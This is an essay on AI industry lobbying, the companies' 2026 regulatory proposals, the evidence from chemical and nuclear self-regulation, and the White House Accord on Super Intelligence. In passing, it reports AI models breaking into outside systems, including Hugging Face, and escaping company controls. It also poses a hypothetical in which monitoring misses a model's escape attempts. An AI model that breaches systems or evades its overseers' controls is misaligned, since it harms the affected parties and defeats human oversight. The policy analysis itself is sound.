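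That contest weakens OpenAI's claim to have supported the RAISE Act. The company may have backed the law, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against the legislator who wrote it. OpenAI can answer that Brockman gave the money as a private citizen, but outsiders still have reason to ask whether the company's leaders would support or oppose a stricter bill that was close to passing.

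Both networks became more cautious as voters turned against AI. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs then lost their largest bet of that election, in South Carolina, and that most of the Republicans they had backed also lost. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

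Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that industries that spend this much tend to get the policies they want. The total is good evidence that a few donors dominate the debate, but it includes money from both sides of the dispute over regulation, so it cannot show that the industry as a whole bought weaker rules.

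Meta set up its own California super PAC with $20 million in August 2025, and *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million on state elections. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that shortly before the November vote, Meta was also strengthening its ties with Democrats, who expected to win the House.

### Anthropic's proposals of 2026

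In June 2026 Anthropic began asking for much more than disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft. To limit abuse, the power would cover only those four dangers and come with protections against political favouritism.

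Amodei also explains why Anthropic had not asked for this earlier. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so an early law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law later. He says the risks became undeniable when Mythos Preview showed how well a model could find flaws in software.

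This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's caution over SB 1047. It fits less well with Amodei's testimony of July 2023, when he had already compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes and asked for tests before release. It also makes the February rewrite harder to justify. If Anthropic thought until 2026 that disclosure was the right kind of law, then governments had been slow to pass a national disclosure law, but they had not failed to pass a stricter one that Anthropic wanted. A national disclosure law would not have solved Anthropic's problem with competitors.

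In his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked governments to make other frontier developers admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had just promised to do. His November essay set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he also extended the power to block, so that officials who followed a defined procedure could stop internal training and internal use as well as public releases.

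Amodei's speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one, though a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers a wait that begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. He estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

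Lifland welcomes the wait but considers it too short. He thinks making the risk very small would take years of slowing down, and that the United States would need an agreement with China to slow down for that long. He would also rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on officials to judge each model, since those judgements are bound to be disputed. If he is right, much of the danger would remain even if Congress passed everything Amodei asks for.

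Amodei has also changed his position on state laws. He now wants a federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further "in most areas" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. Both positions would leave Anthropic open to more regulation than a simple national standard would.

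### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, eight days before Amodei's essay. Its plan would require developers to have the most capable models evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Once the federal system was in place, it would override state laws on the same risks.

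Suppose CAISI found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer would have to publish the finding and explain its response but could still release the model, whereas under Anthropic's plan the government could block the release.

In an analysis of the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that Congress could override state laws in a single vote, while the tests, definitions and qualified assessors that the federal system needs would take years to develop. If Congress moved too early, the state laws would be gone before the federal system worked. OpenAI's text says that preemption should come only with the full framework in place, but Congress might consider the framework to be in place once it had passed the law.

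OpenAI went further on 9 September, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, and wrote that governments should set shared standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". He did not say which body would enforce them. Stanciuc lists compulsory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress, but Lehane described such a test as one OpenAI had introduced for its own model Astra.

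In the same article, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane admitted that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said the recent jump in capabilities had changed its mind. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could do little to help them. According to Stanciuc, Newsom had signed two of the bills the previous day, although Lehane wrote that they were still on their way to him.

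OpenAI's later papers extend its proposals to new subjects more than they add ways to enforce them. On 21 September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards, with common ways to measure capabilities and report incidents. Part II of OpenAI's governance plan asked governments to require developers, and the companies that host their models, to secure their systems, and promised detailed proposals on pacing "soon". Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November proposed shared safety standards as a starting point for the limits they wanted on superintelligence.

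| Proposal | Compulsory testing? | Could the government stop a release? | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 June | Yes, by a federal body | No | Overrides them on frontier safety |
| Anthropic, June | Yes, by government or approved outsiders | Yes | Not a central part of the proposal |
| OpenAI, 9 September | Yes | Wants standards for slowing or stopping; names no enforcer | Supports them until Congress acts |
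| Anthropic, 30 November | Yes | Yes, and internal training too | Mostly leaves states free to go further |

### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are not known to have published federal plans as detailed as these. Google's clearest request is still its March 2025 call for federal law to override state rules on frontier AI. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, has since supported a coordinated slowdown, though that does not amount to supporting any particular law. Meta's spending and its refusal to sign the EU's code suggest that it wants lighter rules than Anthropic does.

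Musk backed SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it, and he has said he supports pacing. But in December 2025 his company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. It would be hard for any of the three companies to claim that it campaigned for strict common limits and failed to get them.

The AI employees' open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), does not ask for such limits either. Its 1,386 signatories want the US government to support the development of tools for slowing automated AI research, but they do not ask for a law requiring companies to use them.

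### Sincere requests or cheap ones

Anthropic's defenders have a good case that its calls for regulation are sincere. It opposed the ban on state laws in 2025, when much of the industry wanted one, and it has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for regulation. It published its request for limits on internal training eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors might have preferred silence. A compulsory wait would also disadvantage the leading developer most, since that company has the most to gain from using its newest model in research.

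The sceptical reading fits the timing better, especially for OpenAI. Altman asked for licences in 2023, when no law was close to passing. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". The company's new requests came as the politics changed, and a company that expects regulation has good reason to propose a mild version first. VandeHei and Allen report that since August OpenAI had been saving policy proposals, including "speed limits" for AI, to publish after elections that it expected to produce a less friendly Washington.

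Lehane told them that the urgency came from rapidly advancing capabilities. This is plausible, since OpenAI's models had escaped its controls in July. A company could also fear both its models and its regulators, and such a company would probably behave much as OpenAI has.

Public opinion makes such requests even less risky for companies. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, and complains that a few executives and officials are making the decisions in private. When most people want rules, a company gains goodwill by asking for them, whether or not it expects any to pass.

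The charge that the proposals protect incumbents is weaker, since Lehane wants the federal rules to cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, and Amodei's tests, like the state laws, would not apply to most start-ups. Some of OpenAI's requests would require rivals to do what OpenAI says it already does, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour. Such rules would require little change at OpenAI but could still make a careless rival safer.

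How the companies act when a strict bill is close to passing would be better evidence. Anthropic's hesitation over SB 1047 is the best precedent, and a second case would show whether its position has changed. If it supported a bill that included a power to block models, and kept supporting it through the final votes, it would be hard to argue that its calls for regulation were only talk. Its complaint about missing rules would be much less convincing if it again asked legislators to remove the strongest enforcement powers.

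The amendments lobbyists request in private would be just as revealing. Outsiders learned what OpenAI had told the EU only because *TIME* asked for the documents. If the companies published their letters and suggested amendments when they sent them, anyone could compare them with the essays. It would also help to know whether Brockman keeps funding Leading the Future now that his company says it wants mandatory rules.

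The clearest test for OpenAI is whether it would support a federal law that leaves state AI laws in force. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and a member could introduce a bill that lets the government block a dangerous model and keeps the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Amodei's November essay commits Anthropic to supporting most of such a bill. To support it, OpenAI would have to give up its June positions that the federal evaluator should not be able to stop a release and that federal law should replace the states' rules.

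## What other industries show about voluntary programmes and regulation

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suspects that promises like Anthropic's displaced tougher regulation, while Drake Thomas of Anthropic says they were meant to lead to it. Researchers have studied the same question in older industries, mostly by looking at pollution. Voluntary action forestalls a law when it makes that law less likely, later or weaker. (Economists usually call this preemption, which is unrelated to federal law overriding state law.) Experiments suggest that even modest voluntary programmes can reduce people's support for strict rules. The US chemical industry ran the best-studied real programme, which had no penalties. Its members cut their pollution no faster than other companies did, though they may have had fewer accidents.

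### How voluntary action can forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models citizens who campaign for a law only if they expect its benefits to outweigh the time and money the campaign takes. In the model, an industry can prevent the campaign by giving them part of what they want in advance.

Suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 40. If the industry does nothing, they campaign, get the law and end up with 60. If the industry takes voluntary measures worth 70 to them, the law would add only 30, so they don't campaign, no law is passed and they end up with 70. The industry also gains if the voluntary measures cost it less than the law would have. In this model the industry keeps citizens out of politics by making them better off, whereas a company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market usually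 tries to make entry less rewarding.

If v is what the industry delivers, citizens won't campaign when 100 − v is no more than 40, so the industry must deliver at least 60 to prevent a campaign. Citizens would have had 60 left after paying for a campaign, so forestalling can't hurt them in this example, as long as they judge v correctly and the industry keeps delivering it.

The example also assumes that a campaign is certain to succeed. If it succeeds with probability p, citizens do not campaign when p(100 − v) is at most 40, so the industry must deliver at least 100 − 40/p to prevent a campaign.

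| Chance that a campaign produces a law | Least the industry must deliver to prevent a campaign |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60 |
| 80% | 50 |
| 50% | 20 |
| 40% or lower | 0 |

An industry that only wants to avoid a law will therefore do less as the law becomes less likely. AI companies may also have loosened their frameworks in 2025 and early 2026 for this reason, since Washington was hostile to regulation and they had less to fear from legislators. Anthropic gives a different reason, blaming careless rivals. A company trying to forestall regulation would be unlikely to fund a campaign for it, yet Anthropic had just donated to one when it dropped its promise to pause. The forestalling explanation fits OpenAI, Google and Meta better, since all three opposed California's SB 1047, but it remains a guess about their motives.

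### When forestalling leaves the public worse off

The most serious danger is that the industry later drops its voluntary measures. Suppose a law would bring citizens benefits of 10 a year for ten years, and campaigning for it would cost them 40, leaving them with 60. The industry voluntarily delivers 7 a year instead, but stops after three years, when citizens have received 21. A law covering the remaining seven years would be worth 70 to them, so they could still campaign at a cost of 40 and finish with 51, which is 9 less than if they had campaigned at the start. If the activists have moved on and a new campaign would cost more than 70, it would not be worth running, and citizens would finish with 21.

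A company can withdraw a voluntary framework by publishing a new version, while legislators who want to repeal a law have to win a vote in public.

Citizens also lose if they overestimate what an industry does voluntarily. If they believe the industry is delivering 70 when it is delivering 20, they don't campaign and end up with 20. The industry usually knows the true figure better than citizens do.

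Even a sincere programme can postpone a better law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a company, a regulator and activists who can boycott the company. When the regulator is active, the company regulates itself to head off public rules, and the activists keep up their boycotts to make those rules more likely. In this model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

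A voluntary programme can also result from political deadlock rather than cause it. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines schemes in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity if they reach environmental goals. Earlier economists had treated these schemes as a cheap way to avoid clumsy regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may be weak tools that a government uses because opponents have blocked an environmental tax. If an industry has a voluntary programme and no law, that is therefore poor evidence that the programme forestalled the law, since the same opposition could explain both. The White House Accord on AI could be a scheme of this kind, because the administration that negotiated it had already ruled out compulsory licensing.

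### Experiments on support for regulation

Researchers can separate these explanations by giving people different information about what companies are doing and then asking whether they want a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran such experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

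The result for officials matters because they help to write and enforce the rules. The result for voters is more worrying than the economic model suggests, because the cost of campaigning can't explain why they lost interest. They just had to answer a survey question, so people who cared only about the law's benefits would have supported it for as long as it added anything at all. Voters may have thought that the companies had dealt with the problem, or that what remained did not justify the costs of a strict rule.

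*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of how a company's adoption of a contested practice, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, affects public support for making that practice compulsory. Support for legislation could rise when companies announced a change, although the effect depended on people's politics. An announcement may raise support by drawing attention to a problem that people then think the law should address.

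These findings may conflict less than they appear to. In the second set of studies, the law would require what some companies were already doing, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. Voluntary action could therefore build support for a law that copies it and weaken support for one that goes further. In AI, voluntary frameworks would then build support for a law requiring every developer to publish a framework, but weaken support for a law that lets the government block a dangerous model. No known study has tested this with AI companies.

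A further problem is that foreigners cannot vote on rules that would protect them. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) used a Swiss referendum to study how voters respond when companies promise to behave well in other countries. As its title states, such promises can reduce the pressure for a law. In the worked example, citizens who give up a campaign keep the 70 themselves, but Swiss voters who are satisfied with a company's promise do not suffer if the company then pollutes a river abroad. Much of the world is in a similar position to the people living by that river, since most leading AI developers answer mainly to American legislators.

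All of these experiments measure attitudes, and a fall in support for a law doesn't show that a legislature will reject it, especially when few voters care about the subject.

### Toxic emissions under the threat of regulation

Maxwell and colleagues also tested part of their theory on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They could not observe the threat of regulation directly, so they used growth in conservation group membership as a proxy, reasoning that better-organised environmentalists can campaign more cheaply. Where the threat grew by this measure, companies reduced their toxic releases.

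This supports the prediction that companies do more when a law is more likely, and it is some of the best evidence that voluntary action can be worthwhile. But growth in conservation groups is an imperfect substitute for the threat of a new law. Places where these groups are growing may also have greener customers, employees who object to pollution, or local officials who enforce existing rules more strictly. Any of these could reduce emissions even if companies didn't fear a new law.

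### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, and that the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

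*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox) describes a programme that somewhat resembles an AI company's framework. Its codes told companies which processes to have, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so at the time of the study.

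Some scholars still expected this to work, because executives might learn new values or useful techniques at the association's meetings, or be ashamed to report poor progress in front of their peers. Others predicted that companies with poor records would join to hide among better ones, and that members would formally adopt the codes without following them.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using pollution figures that US law has required plants to report since 1987. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and branch of the industry.

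Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known companies. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also tested whether companies changed after joining or leaving and found no significant effect, but this test had little data because most members had belonged from the start. The safest reading is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. Members and non-members both improved over the decade, and the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

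Any such comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those that struggle to cut pollution join to get help, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by using the characteristics of a company's other plants. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, but it would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then differs from that of similar plants, membership is the likely cause. The method fails if Dow copies cleaner technology from one plant to another, which companies sometimes do.

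The published study found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because most of the tests in the working paper showed no average effect and several showed increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution intensity. None of these average results suggests that members polluted less because of the programme.

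The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

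| Study | What it measured | Plants and period | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | Toxicity-weighted emissions | 3,606 plants, 1987–1996 | Slower improvement; no significant change on joining or leaving |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Toxicity-weighted pollution | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | 15.9% more pollution |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | Accidents | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | 2.99 fewer a year per 100 plants, or 0.66 fewer by matching |
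| Li and colleagues | Accidents after compulsory outside certification | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | No significant change |

A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, kills its workers and brings lawsuits, whereas routine, legal emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If this is right, a voluntary programme works best where it helps companies do what already serves their interests. An AI company likewise has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its models. It has a weaker commercial reason to spend heavily on preventing a pandemic, because almost all the harm would fall on other people.

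In 2005, the association began requiring members to obtain certification from outsiders. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that this requirement had no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. This suggests that outside audits alone may not repair a weak programme. But accident data may miss an effect if members had already prevented the accidents that were cheap to prevent. The study does not cover pollution, where the programme had performed worst.

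### Whether Responsible Care forestalled anything

Responsible Care did seem to protect the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied how much an accident at one chemical company harmed the others. The harm to other companies grew after a major crisis in the industry and shrank once the programme existed. If the programme reassured outsiders while members polluted as much as ever, it misled them about pollution, though some of the reassurance about accidents may have been justified.

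Responsible Care may also have been meant to protect the industry from new rules. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper cites research by Michael Givel, who used the trade association's previously confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. But none of the studies in the table tests whether the programme delayed or weakened chemical regulation. In 1990, a year after the industry launched Responsible Care, Congress still amended the Clean Air Act to require tight controls on hazardous air pollutants.

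Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial debate among economists over whether voluntary programmes reduce pollution. Some researchers find that they reduce it considerably, and others find, "with equal conviction", that they do nothing or make matters worse.

### The nuclear industry and its regulator

American nuclear power companies set up a more successful programme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who concluded that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Rees notes several differences from Responsible Care. The nuclear programme had fewer members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could punish a company that ignored its peers. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one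 case the commission ordered a shutdown.

One comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, but it fits the finding that companies cut toxic emissions when the threat of regulation grew. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of government regulation or the power of non-governmental organisations. They also need clear and impartial checks, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules as circumstances change.

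On this evidence, voluntary programmes and binding regulation often complement each other. The nuclear institute's inspectors could find problems that a distant regulator might miss, and the regulator could impose penalties unavailable to the institute.

### When voluntary practice becomes law

Voluntary standards sometimes become law almost word for word, which saves time but can make their flaws compulsory. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required the government to turn existing national consensus standards, many of which industry bodies had written for voluntary use, into binding workplace rules. The new regulator quickly had a large rulebook, but some of the standards were trivial or out of date, and in 1978 it revoked hundreds of provisions.

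The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act instead require chemical plants to match the pollution control that the cleanest plants of the same type have already achieved. When a few companies install better equipment, their rivals may eventually have to do the same. A company that is ahead can profit from this, and Innes and Sam (2008) list it among the motives for voluntary pollution cuts. A company may reduce its emissions to deter environmental groups from lobbying for a law, or to encourage a stricter standard that raises its rivals' costs.

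A similar AI law could require every frontier developer to match the best classifiers or security that any of them uses, so one company's restraint would have more effect. It could also discourage a company from adopting an expensive safeguard first, if the law would never let the company remove it.

### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, which makes some of these problems smaller. A careless developer can't easily go unnoticed among 150 others, and each company can watch what its main rivals do. Most of the leading developers already have frameworks, so which kinds of company join matters less than whether they follow through. But having so few companies also makes it easier for voluntary action to forestall regulation. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary action reduced support for regulation most when the whole industry took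 part, and in AI it can look as if the whole industry is taking part when only a few companies have signed up.

The nuclear programme was small too, but its members had little reason to fear that a rival would take their customers while they fixed a safety problem. AI companies do fear this, and they base their case for common rules on it. They also have no American regulator that can shut down a dangerous model.

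The weakness of Responsible Care's codes applies fairly directly to AI frameworks, because in both cases companies choose their own targets and mostly judge their own progress. Anthropic's old promise to pause was firmer than anything in the chemical codes, but the public goals that partly replaced it are more like those codes. Anthropic does publish much more about its reasoning than the chemical companies had to.

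The results of voluntary programmes are much harder to measure in AI than in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, because a law made thousands of plants report their emissions every year, and they doubted that anyone could do a similar study in most other industries. They chose emissions over accidents partly because accidents are rare and reveal little about how well a company performs. Catastrophes caused by AI are rarer still, and there are only about a dozen companies to compare. Reports of smaller incidents, which California already requires, could become a partial substitute. Until then, the public will struggle to tell how well a framework is working.

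The public is also unsure what a law would be worth. If a law would be worth 100 to citizens but they think it is worth only 30, they won't spend 40 campaigning for it, even if the industry does nothing. Companies hold much of the evidence that could correct this mistake, so a framework that requires them to publish bad news could increase the pressure for a law, while one that mainly reassures people would reduce it. The same company can have both effects, since a detailed report on a model's dangers usually ends by explaining why the company went ahead.

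Speed is probably the biggest difference between AI and these industries. The chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, King and Lenox's results appeared in 2000, and outside certification became compulsory in 2005. Anthropic published the first AI framework in 2023. If similar results took as long to appear, they would come in 2034, when the models the framework was written for will be long obsolete. AI companies also change their frameworks much more often than the chemical industry changed its codes, so a campaign that disbands because of this year's promises may face different ones next year.

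The Bhopal gas leak would have met OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Congress took two years after the disaster to require American plants to report their toxic emissions, and six years to require strict controls on hazardous air pollution. AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

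## Whether AI companies' frameworks have led to law or stood in for it

The chemical industry's programme does not clearly show whether voluntary action delays laws. For AI, the text of recent laws gives part of the answer. Legislators in Brussels, California and New York borrowed much from the companies' voluntary frameworks, although the two states left out the promise to stop. In Washington, the Trump administration has collected pledges instead of proposing a safety law. But it opposed strict rules before it had those pledges, so the pledges may be more a result of that opposition than a cause of it.

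### What legislators took from the companies

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Anthropic claims only that the principles behind the frameworks "helped to inform" early AI policy. The texts of these laws and rules support Anthropic's claim, though the company has an interest in making it.

| Subject | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | EU code of practice, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
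|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Safety levels based on dangerous abilities, with the next level defined in advance | Measurable tiers of risk, including at least one the model has not reached | Describe how the company sets its thresholds |
| Theft of the model | Have set security in place before training a more dangerous model | State which attackers the security must stop, and meet that goal | Describe how the company secures unreleased model weights |
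| Holding back | Pause training or delay release if safeguards are not ready | Go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable | Describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy |

New York's law closely follows California's on all three subjects. California's legislators acknowledged that their law, SB 53, built on companies' voluntary practice. In the bill's findings, they wrote that major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not every developer reported consistently enough to protect the public. They gave this inconsistency as a reason to make reporting compulsory.

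SB 53 also drew on sources other than the companies. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure President Biden had used in a 2023 executive order. Its phrase "unreleased model weights" appears in the commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI credits the idea of a responsible scaling policy to METR, the outside evaluator. Legislators could have taken the idea from METR too, but the companies had shown that a business could operate under such a policy.

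The laws differ most in the last row of the table. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and its classifiers didn't work yet, Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to wait. A signatory of the EU code has to wait unless it judges the risk acceptable, whereas a Californian developer can go ahead unless its own framework rules that out.

The frameworks do not appear to have convinced legislators that a duty to stop was unnecessary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks when the legislatures of California and New York voted to prohibit the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Legislators knew what companies were doing voluntarily and voted for more, though neither prohibition became law.

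In each state, however, the kind of law that survived was one that most large developers already nearly complied with. That fits the survey experiments on other industries, but opposition from the companies would have had the same effect.

### What the laws put back into company documents

The law has also influenced companies' frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. Three months later, the EU code listed harmful manipulation among four risks that every signatory must assess. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators, accordingly covers manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. The coverage is thin, since OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. But without the code, OpenAI might have had no public framework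 that covered the subject.

The law also led OpenAI to use a lower threshold for severe harm in its document for regulators. The threshold there is close to California's, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be well above the threshold in the regulatory document but far below the one in the voluntary framework.

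### Pledges in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more had joined a year later. The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. There were no penalties for breaking these promises. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so both they and the White House presented the commitments as an interim measure before law.

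In the United States, AI companies' voluntary frameworks were followed by a short-lived federal reporting requirement. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025, and no federal duty to report replaced it.

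In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. METR's December 2025 comparison of published frameworks covers ten of the original sixteen signatories, so most of them published one. Some were late. xAI, for example, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit in February 2025 and finished it six months later.

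Britain, which hosted the Seoul summit with South Korea, planned to make AI companies' safety promises compulsory. In November 2024 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the voluntary agreements with developers were working and that he would legislate to make them binding. He treated their success as a reason to legislate. The government then delayed the bill, reportedly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and had not introduced one by the end of 2025.

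In an open letter in August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google denied this. The signatories asked the company to honour its promises, rather than using the alleged breach to argue for a law.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

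Six companies signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in both 2023 and 2024, are not among the signatories.

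The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
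- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, and agreed on five dates. The table follows the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

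| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and by when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put basic standards for the controls into effect |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

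The Accord goes further than the law on outside checks. California and New York do not require an independent audit, and the Illinois requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. But hiring an auditor is a much smaller step than completing an audit, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The last item is a weaker commitment still, since the White House said only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

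The Accord asks for less on stopping than the Seoul commitments did. None of its four layers includes a capability threshold or a promise to hold a model back. Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a company's monitoring misses half of its model's attempts to escape. The auditor reports to the board committee, which is supposed to ensure that the company repairs the monitoring. The committee could let the company keep training in the meantime without anyone breaching the Accord, and no official could fine the company even if there were a breach.

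### How officials have used the pledges

The Accord is the clearest case of an American government treating a voluntary pledge as its answer to the problem. It followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, when pressure for a law might have been strongest. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it "formalizes industry self-regulation as Washington's response" to those failures. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke approvingly that day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

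Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

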